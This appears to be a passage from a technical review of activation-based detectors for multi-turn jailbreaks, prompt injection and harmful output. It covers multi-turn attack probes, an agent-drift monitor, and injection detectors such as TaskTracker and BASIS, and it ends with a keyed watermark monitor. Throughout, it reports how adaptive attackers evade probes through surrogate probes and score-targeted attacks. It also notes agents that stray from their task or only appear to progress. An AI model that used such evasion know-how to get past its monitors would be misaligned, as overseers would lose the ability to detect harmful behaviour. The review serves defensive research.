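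The next table gives the ranges across the four models. In the last two columns, Kulkarni left the source out of the training data.

| Source of the test conversations | Detected | False alarms | Detected, source left out | False alarms, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 89.2–95.5% | 0.5–2.0% | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 52.3–58.3% | 4.9–6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 99.5–100% | no harmless cases | 0% | no harmless cases |

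If one in a hundred real conversations were an attack, about one in eleven of the Qwen probe's flags would be correct, given its rates on LMSYS.

A more basic problem with the LMSYS results is that the labels come from OpenAI's moderation filter, which classifies the text of each message. An attack made up of innocent-looking messages would therefore be labelled harmless. The results measure how well the probe reproduces a text filter's judgements. They can't show whether it finds attacks that text filters miss, and finding those attacks is the main reason for building the probe.

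### Intent or the style of the data

The tests that left one source out of training suggest that the probe relies heavily on the style of each source. It detected none of the SafeDialBench attacks until its training data included examples from that benchmark, and then detected nearly all of them. This may be the shortcut that Fomin found, in which a probe detects the dataset instead of the harm. Kulkarni attributes the results to different types of attack in each source, which could explain the misses but not the false alarms on every harmless LMSYS conversation.

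Kulkarni's attacks and harmless conversations cover the same subjects, which prevents the probe from relying on obvious keywords. But the same LLM wrote both types under different instructions and may have given them different styles, so the probe could be relying on style instead.

Another control used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Removing the 1,000 most important of 65,536 features reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Kulkarni concludes that the probe detects movement rather than content. But the other 64,536 features may carry much of the same content, and the features together made up 93.9% of the total importance across the classifier's inputs.

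Without the vectors, the five measures of movement detected 87% to 93% of attacks but also flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. A simple threshold on cumulative drift detected nearly every attack but flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations evidently often move a lot too, perhaps because people often change the subject. The probe gets its precision from the vectors, which contain information about content and style as well as any sign of intent.

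Kulkarni removed the message number, t, from the features because it revealed the conversation's length, but dividing cumulative drift by mean drift recovers the number, since the result is always t − 1. In the burglar-alarm example, 18 / 4.5 = 4, which identifies the fifth message. The trees can approximate this ratio, and the message number is a useful clue in the synthetic data, where the first adversarial turn comes on average 81% of the way through an attack.

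*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how misleading conversation length can be. Ozmen and Majumdar used similar measures of movement to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed, and got an AUROC of 0.99. But successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They used vectors from separate text encoders and compared attacks only with other attacks, so the size of the drop may not apply to Kulkarni's probes. Those probes detected fewer attacks in the longest LMSYS conversations, so they don't simply flag anything long. A better control would cut attacks and harmless conversations to the same number of turns.

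A detector that uses a different internal signal also performed better in tests with synthetic conversations than with real ones. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied gradients, which describe how a model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Their detector compares the gradient for an answer beginning with "Sure" to the typical gradient for harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.98 when an LLM had written the harmless conversations and 0.76 when they came from real users. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Against successful Crescendo attacks, the detector did no better than guessing when it scored one message at a time, and worse than guessing when it scored three together.

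### Comparison with text filters

Kulkarni compared the probes with three ready-made text filters on the mixed test set:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| LLM Guard | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.2% | 76.3% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| Kulkarni's probes | 85.3–89.4% | 2.4–4.0% |

The first three were not trained on these sources, as Kulkarni acknowledges, while the probes were trained on examples from every source. The word-frequency classifier is a fairer comparison because Kulkarni trained it on the same conversations, but it is very simple.

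Stronger text detectors exist. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one that summarises each turn as a vector and looks for patterns across the turns. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of attacks, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.84 for a smaller text-based system that also tracks how a user's intent changes. Neither result is directly comparable with Kulkarni's because the test data differ. The evidence shows that the probes beat three ready-made filters on familiar data, but it doesn't show that activations are better than text for this task.

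### Thresholds and attackers who adapt

Kulkarni's threshold of 0.5 is a default and doesn't correspond to any particular detection rate. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a way to choose a threshold for any score that a system updates during a conversation. To stop a share γ of attacks, the provider collects n known attacks and sets a threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them before the first harmful answer. With 99 known attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 90 of them. A new attack then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, provided it comes from the same population as the known ones. The method doesn't limit false alarms, and its guarantee no longer holds when attackers change their tactics.

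Kulkarni simulated an evasive attacker by moving the vector of each adversarial turn towards the vector before it. Detection stayed at 88% to 89% when this removed 30% of the drift, and fell below half only when it removed 80% to 90%. But real attackers change words rather than vectors, and Kulkarni did not test conversations written to evade the probe. All four monitored models are open, so an attacker could also use a surrogate probe.

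Kulkarni also argues that an attacker can't control how the model's activations respond to the accumulated conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments count against this, because ordinary-looking messages moved the activations towards harmless ones even though nobody had designed the messages to fool a probe.

### Tracking an agent through its actions

An AI agent can similarly drift away from its task through steps that each look reasonable. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor for this drift called Role–Goal–Evidence (RGE). It uses the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and has no access to activations or hidden reasoning.

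After each step, an LLM fills in a fixed form about what the agent did. Fixed rules turn the form into three scores between 0 and 1. They measure how far the agent has strayed from its permitted role, from the user's goal, and from the available evidence. The monitor combines them into one deviation score, u_t, which is roughly their average plus an extra amount if all three are high. It then keeps a running total in which older deviations gradually fade:

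s_t = 0.85 s_{t−1} + u_t

The monitor raises an alarm if u_t reaches 0.75 or s_t reaches 0.65, and some other rules can also trigger one. In one test, an agent had to turn a computer's volume up to maximum. It finished at step 4 but kept going with what looked like checks. The deviation at step 5 was 0.47, too low for an alarm. At step 6 it fell to 0.38, but the total rose to 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.78, which triggered an alarm.

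He, Wang and Zhang tested RGE on 248 recorded sessions of desktop, financial and clinical work. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the form, RGE detected drift with an F1 score above 93% and flagged at most 4.2% of harmless sessions in each area. It was much less reliable at catching agents that only appeared to make progress or carried on after finishing. The GPT-4o version caught 30 of 31 such cases in desktop work, where the screen usually shows that a task is complete, but only 1 of 26 in finance and 1 of 30 in clinical work.

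RGE passed a test that would be useful for Kulkarni's probe. The researchers kept the actions from harmless sessions and replaced the user's instructions with those for another task. The deviation score nearly always rose, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, so the monitor was responding to how the actions related to the task, not just to the session's style. Kulkarni proposes, as future work, comparing attacks with harmless conversations on the same topic.

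Reading activations could give an earlier warning, because RGE can only raise an alarm after an agent does something outside its task. RGE's alarms came on average between zero and one step after the drift began, while Kulkarni's probes flagged some attacks before the attacker made the request openly. A probe also avoids an extra LLM call at every step. But it needs access to the model's weights and new labelled data for every model, and its score is harder to explain than a record of which action broke which limit. Neither paper tests both methods on the same sessions, so it is unclear whether probes would catch the financial and clinical cases that RGE missed.

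## Detecting planted instructions by how the model reads them

An assistant that summarises a user's email reads text written by other people, so a prompt injection can arrive in an email that looks ordinary. A filter can't just search for instructions, because legitimate emails often contain instructions for the human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Some detectors instead use the model's internal state to estimate whether the model has taken the text as an instruction to itself.

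### Comparing the model before and after it reads

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced an early detector of this kind, TaskTracker. It records the last token's vector h twice, once for the user's request alone and once for the request followed by the outside text. Both times it adds a prompt for the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. A linear probe then reads the difference:

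Δ = h(request + outside text) − h(request)

If the outside text only supplies information, the model's task should stay roughly the same. A planted instruction adds another task, which shows up in Δ. An attacker who writes an email usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so even with the model's weights they can't compute Δ in advance.

The team trained the probe by planting harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, in encyclopedia paragraphs. Its training data contained no attacks, but it detected planted jailbreaks and malicious requests with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. It also distinguished injections from harmless text that contained the same questions phrased as part of the passage. On a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC for this test was 0.997 at a late layer and 0.618 at the first.

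People who knew how TaskTracker worked had more success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. One successful email reads like a note from a stressed colleague who needs a confirmation sent at once and offers pizza and beer as thanks. In the scenario where participants also had to make the assistant, GPT-4o-mini, leak a figure from another email, 44.0% of the teams that tried got past TaskTracker, compared with 60.0% for a commercial text classifier, 31.8% for an LLM judge, and 16.6% for all the defences together.

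The contest also showed that injections often fail even without a detector. In its first phase, the assistant called the email tool in 34,000 of the 183,000 attacks that the defences detected, and in 7,200 of the 180,000 that they didn't. Attacks that escaped detection were less likely to work on the model, but even among the detected attacks, more than four in five wouldn't have triggered the tool.

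### Presence and obedience

TaskTracker's signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the planted task. Its developers consider this an advantage, because detecting an instruction is easier than predicting its effect. That is reasonable if the system only records a flag. If the system refuses to answer whenever it detects a planted instruction, the user loses the summary even when the model would have written it correctly. Anyone who can add text to a document could then stop the assistant from working on it by planting an instruction.

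The same problem affects monitors that review an agent's work afterwards. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that a text-based baseline flagged 17.0% of the attacks that agents had resisted, because the planted words were still in the record.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use one probe to estimate whether an injection is present and another to estimate whether the model will obey it. Both read the model's attention. To update a token's vector, each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token up to that point a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. The weights add up to 1. BASIS uses the weights for the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For each head, it adds up the weights on the developer's instruction, S_ins, and those on the outside text, S_data, and computes

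ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data).

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the instruction, 0.10 on the outside text and the remaining 0.60 on formatting tokens. Then ρ is 0.75. If an injection shifts the head's attention so that the instruction gets 0.12 and the outside text gets 0.28, ρ falls to 0.30.

Both probes are logistic regressions on these ratios, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The presence probe learns from clean and attacked inputs. On Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, it uses only about ten of them. The obedience probe learns only from attacked inputs, which the team labelled by running the model and checking whether it followed the injection. It typically uses between 100 and 300 heads. In use, both scores are ready before the model writes its first word, and BASIS combines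 them as follows:

reject the input if p_presence > τ_p and p_obedience > τ_b; otherwise let the model answer.

With both thresholds at 0.5, BASIS passes a clean film review with a presence score of 0.02. It also passes a review with scores of 0.99 for presence and 0.10 for obedience, because the model will probably ignore the injection. It rejects a third review with scores of 0.99 and 0.85.

The presence score is much worse than the obedience score at predicting which injections the model will obey. Across six models and four tasks, its AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe. A single probe trained on all the inputs to predict obedience reached 0.949, so the benefit comes mostly from predicting obedience, and using two probes adds very little.

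### How often BASIS is right

Qin and colleagues' main example is Qwen3-8B classifying reviews as positive or negative, while attackers try to make it output some other phrase. With a moderately protective prompt, the model obeyed 50 of 500 injections. BASIS rejected 47 of those 50, a recall of 94.0%. The three that got through are 0.6% of all the attacks. BASIS also rejected 41 of the 450 attacks that the model would have resisted, or 9.1%, whereas the presence probe alone rejected all of them. (Another table in the paper gives 1.2% and 6.2% for the same setting, presumably because of different thresholds.)

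The residual success rate depends on the model as well as the detector:

residual attack success = share of attacks obeyed × (1 − recall) = 10% × 6% = 0.6%.

The next table shows how BASIS did with the same type of prompt on the larger Qwen3-32B. The recall for this model is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model and task | Attacks obeyed without BASIS | Recall on obeyed attacks | Residual attack success | Resisted attacks rejected |
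|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 10.0% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, sentiment | 75.8% | 96.0% | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reading comprehension | 28.6% | 83.9% | 4.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, summarisation | 73.4% | 83.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, translation | 58.8% | 74.1% | 15.2% | 27.7% |

The main example is one of the easier cases. On translation, about one attack in seven still succeeded, and BASIS rejected more than a quarter of the attacks that the model would have resisted.

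A better prompt sometimes makes the detector almost unnecessary. When the developer's prompt repeated the task after the outside text, none of the 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task succeeded. Qin and colleagues measure a prompt's robustness as 1 minus the average obedience score. For Qwen3-32B, robustness rose from 0.206 with the simplest prompt to 0.837 with one that repeated the task and warned the model to ignore instructions in the text. Across 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, this measure correlated at −0.99 with the attack success rate.

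### Probes that learn the setting

The presence probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for every model and task, even when the team trained it on one type of attack and tested it on another. But all the attack types ended with the same sentence telling the model to output nothing else, so they were more alike than their names suggest. The clean inputs were ordinary task data, such as film reviews and news articles, with no planted text of any kind. The probe may therefore have scored perfectly because the test was easy.

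Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that such scores can be misleading for agents. These probes are usually trained to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked sessions. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, injections arrive at predictable points and lengthen the tool's output. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

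Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested probes on the same moment without the injection (a "clean twin") and on harmless notices formatted like an attack ("look-alikes"). They then added both kinds of example to the training data. The table gives medians over six open models. The false-alarm figures use a threshold of 0.5, and the last column uses one that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

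| Probe | Applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions to people flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | familiar | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| With matched examples | familiar | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |
| Usual training | new | 70% | 94% | 82% | 80% |
| With matched examples | new | 6% | 10% | 15% | 82% |

The added examples reduced false alarms. Most of the increase in successful attacks caught came from fitting the classifier differently, which already caught 91% of them in familiar applications on the original data.

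This matters in practice because, as Kale and Vishwanath note, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. TaskTracker is less exposed to the position problem because it compares two states of the same conversation. BASIS hasn't had a comparable test with look-alikes.

The labels in this study mark whether the agent had read an injection, not whether it obeyed. But in new applications, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the improved probe missed. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection can evidently pick up some of the difference between instructions that affect the model and those that don't.

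### Attackers who can see BASIS's scores

Qin and colleagues also gave attackers access to the probes' scores. In the hardest test, which targeted the obedience probe, the model obeyed 45 of 50 attacks and BASIS stopped 33 of those 45. Recall fell to 73.3%, and the 12 missed attacks raised residual success to 24.0%. With so few attacks, the 95% interval for recall is about 59% to 84%.

Residual success rose from 0.6% to 24.0% for two reasons. The new attacks worked on the model 90% of the time instead of 10%, which would have raised residual success to 5.4% even if recall had stayed at 94.0%. The rest of the increase came from the fall in recall.

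No attack got through in the other three adaptive tests. Two of these targeted the presence probe, and BASIS rejected all 99 attacks that the model obeyed. BASIS rejects only when both scores are high, so the presence probe must have detected every one. This rule lets an attacker succeed by getting past only one of the two probes. Rejecting on presence alone might have stopped more of the attacks in the hardest test, but it would also have blocked every harmless task that came with an injection the model could resist. All these tests used one model, one task and one prompt.

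### Where the model's response can still change

If obedience depends on a particular stage of the computation, a detector could probe that stage. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for such a stage in Qwen3-4B, which played a customer service agent for a fictional company. In cases where the model obeyed an injection, they replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the average vector from cases where it resisted. Then they let the model continue and checked whether it still obeyed.

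Replacing the vector in the first half of the network made little difference, but replacing it at layer 24 of 36 made the model resist in about 90% of cases. A probe could detect whether an attack was present from the first layer, so the model represents the injection long before its response is settled. Layer 24 may not be where the response is determined, however, because replacing the output of either of its two main components had a much smaller effect. This suggests that the relevant information had built up in earlier layers, so Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a point of leverage.

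The effect was much weaker with more varied attacks from two public collections, where the replacement worked in only 12% of cases. It also didn't carry over to agents that use tools. In tests with Mistral-7B, replacing the vector did no better than inserting a random one of the same size. Probes still perfectly detected whether a tool's output contained an injection, but they predicted obedience with an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54, barely better than guessing, on another. The samples were small, at 62 and 24 cases. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that BASIS's obedience probe would work as well for an agent acting over many steps as for a model classifying reviews.

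Wen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on layer 24 to separate injections from harmless requests. They chose the layer by studying obedience, but the classifier is a presence probe. To make the test hard, they used 100 harmless questions containing vocabulary found in attacks. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, meaning it would score a random injection above a random harmless question 99.3% of the time. ProtectAI's public text classifier scored 0.709.

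The team argues that the probe's accuracy supports its account of layer 24, since probes on the first and last layers scored only 0.888 and 0.892. But the team reports results for only those three layers, and a layer can be good for detecting attacks without having any special role in obedience. The comparison with the text classifier also gives the probe an advantage, because the team trained the probe on injections against the same fictional company.

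### Using a probe and a text classifier together

The probe lost its advantage when an attacker targeted its score. At a 5% false-positive rate, its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.475, while the model still followed the injections. The text classifier's recall on the same attacks fell only from 0.625 to 0.600. These figures are consistent with a test of 40 injections in which the number caught fell from 40 to 19 for the probe and from 25 to 24 for the text classifier.

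So the attack exploited something specific to the probe, and the text classifier became the better detector of the two. A system that flags an input when either detector does would catch at least 60% of these attacks. If the two made their mistakes independently, it would catch

1 − (1 − 0.475)(1 − 0.600) = 79%.

Flagging an input when either detector fires would cause more false alarms, up to 10% of harmless inputs if the two detectors never flag the same ones. Requiring both to fire would keep false alarms at 5% or less, but if they detect attacks independently, it would catch only 0.475 × 0.600 = 28.5% of the attacks. Anthropic's system for Claude uses a weighted average of the two scores instead. Wen and colleagues did not test any combination, but they recommend their probe only as a complement to other defences.

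The email contest offers some evidence that the two detectors' errors are close to independent. When its organisers replayed the first phase's attacks, the text classifier caught 60.4% of those that had triggered the email tool, and TaskTracker on Phi-3 caught 76.1%. Together they caught 89.0%, close to the 90.5% expected from independent errors. But the contestants had mostly faced one detector at a time, so they had little reason to look for attacks that fool both, as an attacker facing both would.

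Some contestants had to beat every defence at once, and in the scenario with the leaked figure, about one team in six managed it. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. By then the organisers had updated both detectors, revised the LLM judge's prompt and added a filter for attacks that resembled earlier ones, so they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

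## A monitor built on a secret key

Keeping a probe's weights secret may not stop an attacker. Two people who train probes for harmful requests on the same model usually end up with nearly the same probe, so anyone with a similar model can build a good surrogate. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have proposed a monitor that avoids this problem. The provider picks a random direction and trains the model so that its activations point that way when it writes something harmful.

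### Why ordinary probes are easy to copy

A linear probe measures how far an activation vector points in one direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 small open models, using only 100 prompts of each kind per model. The resulting probes had an average AUROC of 0.982. Two ways of calculating the direction gave results only 9° apart on average.

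The choice of tokens makes a bigger difference. Directions calculated from the last token were about 73° away from those calculated from the highest values across the prompt. But each kind still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 when Llorente-Saguer applied it to the other kind of activations. An attacker who guesses wrongly how the provider reads the model would still have a surrogate that detects harm, though an attack tuned to one direction might not fool the other.

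The attacker doesn't need exactly the same model either. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four open base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. Probes don't always transfer this well. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found that chat training turned the direction by 73°, and the base model's probe caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted to the chat model. Still, a company that builds its product on Llama or Qwen should assume that outsiders can imitate its probe.

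*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) found that probes which usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks could miss nearly all of those optimised to evade them.

HiddenDetect, which Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed for models that read both images and text, is even easier for anyone who has the model to reproduce, because it uses a list of words common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", instead of a trained classifier. At several layers, it converts the last token's vector into scores for possible next words and measures how strongly those scores favour the listed words. It flags a prompt that moves the model towards refusing, even if the model goes on to answer. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 across three models.

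In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on text models against attackers with full access to the model and the detector. They set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Its recall was 83% on ordinary attacks, but against these attackers it fell to 4% on Llama 2 7B and 0% on Vicuna 7B. The attacks still worked on the models, with success rates of 81% and 90% respectively. None of the three other detectors tested caught more than 28% of the attacks designed for it.

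The team's own detector did much better, with a recall of 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. At every layer, it measures how closely harmless examples surround the prompt. It then turns these distances into ranks, which the attackers couldn't optimise directly, so they used an approximation. The detector has no secret, and a better approximation might lower its recall.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

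In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's design is hard to keep secret because many people use it for years, and it is hard to replace once it leaks, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it.

Ordinary probes don't meet this standard, because an attacker who knows the design and has a similar model can reconstruct most of what the provider wanted to hide. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a defence for image classifiers that explicitly follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It assumes the attacker knows the system's architecture and training data and can see the classifier's outputs, but doesn't have the key.

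*Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to LLMs. A watermark is a hidden signal that only someone with a key can detect. Companies normally put watermarks in a model's text to show where it came from, but this one is in the activations that produce the text. The attacker knows how the monitor works and can send the model unlimited prompts, but can't see the key or the monitor's verdicts. To keep its verdicts hidden, the monitor has to flag answers silently instead of blocking them.

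### Planting a secret direction

The key is a seed for a random number generator. From it, the provider generates a vector w as long as the model's activation vectors, drawing each entry independently from a normal distribution. The monitor compares w with the activation vector h of each token using their cosine similarity:

c = (h·w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if h = (1, 2, 2) and w = (2, 1, 2), then h·w is 8 and both vectors have length 3, so c = 8/9, or about 0.89.

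The team's main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has activation vectors with 3,584 entries. In a space that large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√3,584 = 0.017, so about 95% of pairs are between 88° and 92° apart. An attacker who draws their own key therefore learns almost nothing about the provider's direction.

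At first w has nothing to do with harm, so the team fine-tunes the model to connect the two. The training data are harmful and harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A public text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, marks the first unsafe token in each harmful answer, and training ignores everything before it. Otherwise the monitor might learn to react to the polite phrases with which many answers begin. The loss for each answer is

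harmful: loss = Σ_t (KL_t − λ r_t c_t)

harmless: loss = Σ_t (KL_t + λ r_t c_t)

Here c_t is the cosine similarity at token t, and the constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 over the tokens used in training, because harmful answers often become more explicit as they go on. KL_t measures how much the model's next-token predictions differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model, and is 0 if they are the same.

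Suppose that λ is 5 and that a token has r_t = 0.5, c_t = 0.3 and KL_t = 0.2. In a harmful answer, it contributes 0.2 − 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.55 to the loss. In a harmless one, it contributes 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. Training lowers the loss, so it turns the activations towards w in harmful answers and away from w in harmless ones, while the KL term discourages it from changing what the model writes. (Aremu and colleagues describe the harmless activations as perpendicular to w, but the formula rewards turning them past that point. Either would leave a gap for the monitor to detect.)

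The team trained 72 versions with different settings. The best version used a low learning rate, λ = 5, and a layer about four-fifths of the way through the network. Fine-tuning took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

### Scoring an answer

As the model writes an answer, the provider records c_t for each token and computes a weighted average:

T = Σ_t a_t c_t / Σ_t a_t

The weights a_t determine how much each token counts. The monitor flags the answer if T is above a threshold τ.

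To set the threshold τ, the team scores a separate collection of harmless answers and picks the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. With 1,000 answers, τ would lie between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The team sets τ once for each key, before testing any attacks, and doesn't change it afterward. Like an ordinary probe, the monitor needs very little extra computation.

Averaging over the whole answer can hide a short harmful passage, as mean pooling did in Google's tests. Aremu and colleagues found that the monitor missed some answers that contained only a little harmful material or presented it indirectly, for instance as a story.

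### Results on ordinary attacks

The team compared its monitor with two public text classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and with ActProbe, a detector that uses no key and reads activations much as HiddenDetect does. The table shows AUROC for four kinds of attack designed without any monitor in mind.

| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | ActProbe | Keyed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and misspellings | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
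| Nested role play | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Translation | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The keyed monitor did best on three of the four, though its lead over ActProbe was small. It also worked on other models. On BeaverTails, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo was within two points of the Qwen results.

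These AUROC values overstate how well the monitor would work in use. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed between 34% and 68% of the harmful answers. It did worst against AutoDAN, where it missed 68% and ActProbe missed 75%. ActProbe did clearly better on encodings and misspellings, missing 33% compared with the monitor's 46%.

In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 attacks, the keyed monitor would flag between 32 and 66 of the attacks if they all succeeded, along with about 10,000 harmless answers. It is more useful against someone who wants many harmful answers. If each has a 68% chance of going unflagged, independently of the others, the chance that ten all go unflagged is 0.68^10, or about 2%. But if false flags are also independent, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one. A provider would therefore have to look for users with unusually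 many flags.

### Attacks built on surrogates

The key is mainly meant to stop attackers from practising on a surrogate. To test this, the team changed AutoDAN so it also rewarded prompts that got past a surrogate of each monitor.

| Monitor | Surrogate | Evasion rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | a smaller Qwen3Guard | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard | a smaller Qwen3Guard | 0.79 |
| ActProbe | a separately trained probe | 0.93 |
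| Keyed monitor | the same monitor with another key | 0.37 |

Practising on a surrogate raised the evasion rate against ActProbe from 0.75 to 0.93, as expected if a second probe finds nearly the same direction as the first. It lowered the rate against the keyed monitor from 0.68 to 0.37. Aremu and colleagues explain that getting past one random key doesn't help with another. This explains why practising didn't help, but not why the attack did so much worse than it did without practice.

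An attacker who knows the design can also choose not to use a surrogate. Plain AutoDAN had an evasion rate of 0.68, which is a fairer estimate than 0.37 of what the tested attackers could achieve. The corresponding figures are 0.93 for ActProbe and at least 0.79 for Qwen3Guard. The key still gives the monitor an advantage, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

The team also trained monitors with several keys and tested attacks built for one key on the monitors with all the other keys. With the matching key, the evasion rate was 1.00 because the team had kept only attacks that evaded that monitor. With the other keys, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.59 and averaged 0.37. The direction matters, since the monitors were otherwise built in the same way.

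Aremu and colleagues suspect that the remaining 37% comes from answers that produce a weak watermark whatever the key. This is plausible because the key determines where the activations move when the model writes something harmful, but the model must first recognise the content as harmful. An answer the model doesn't recognise as harmful would get a low score under every key.

If this is right, an attacker could look for such answers by testing prompts against several keys at once. The team tried this with 1,000 candidate prompts. Only 16 drew harmful answers and got past monitors with four different keys. Of those 16, 6 also got past a monitor with a fifth key.

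Of the candidates, 1.6% passed all four monitors, and 37.5% of those passed the fifth. These results are very close to what independent keys would produce. If each key were an independent test with a 37% pass rate, 0.37^4 = 1.9% of candidates would pass all four, and 37% of those would pass the fifth. If instead 37% of harmful answers were weak under every key and the rest under none, 37% of candidates would pass all four, and all of those would pass the fifth. The results therefore count against the team's own explanation for the remaining transfer.

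But 16 prompts is a very small sample. The 95% interval for the share that pass the fifth key is 18% to 61%, so practising on four keys might help a good deal or not at all. The 1.9% figure also assumes that every candidate gets a harmful answer. If only half did, independence would predict about nine successes rather than the 16 observed, which would suggest that some answers are weak under many keys after all.

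In another test, the attacker used a surrogate built on a different model, Mistral-7B, with its own key. The team sent the resulting attacks to Qwen2.5-7B, first without a monitor and then with the watermark.

| Attack | Harmful answers, no monitor | Harmful and unflagged, keyed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings and misspellings | 19.3% | 4.6% |
| Nested role play | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Translation | 24.2% | 13.2% |
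| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 31.7% | 0.5% |

These are shares of all attacks, so they are lower than evasion rates, which are shares of harmful answers only. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives rough evasion rates of 2% for AutoDAN and 55% for translated requests. They are rough because fine-tuning may have changed how often the model gives harmful answers. AutoDAN's evasion rate was about 2%, 37% or 68% depending on how the attacker prepared the prompts, so no single figure describes the monitor's robustness.

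### What has to stay secret

Someone who obtained the key could fine-tune the open Qwen model in the same way and practise on a close copy of the provider's system. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change, but changing this one requires another round of fine-tuning and a new threshold, and produces a slightly different model. This takes only four hours of computing for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the provider of a much larger model would presumably also have to repeat its safety and quality tests.

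The fine-tuned weights have to stay secret as well. Training makes the activations for harmful answers point towards w and those for harmless answers point away from it, so someone with the weights could probably estimate w by comparing the two averages. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it only as an online service, but it would do little for one that publishes the fine-tuned model.

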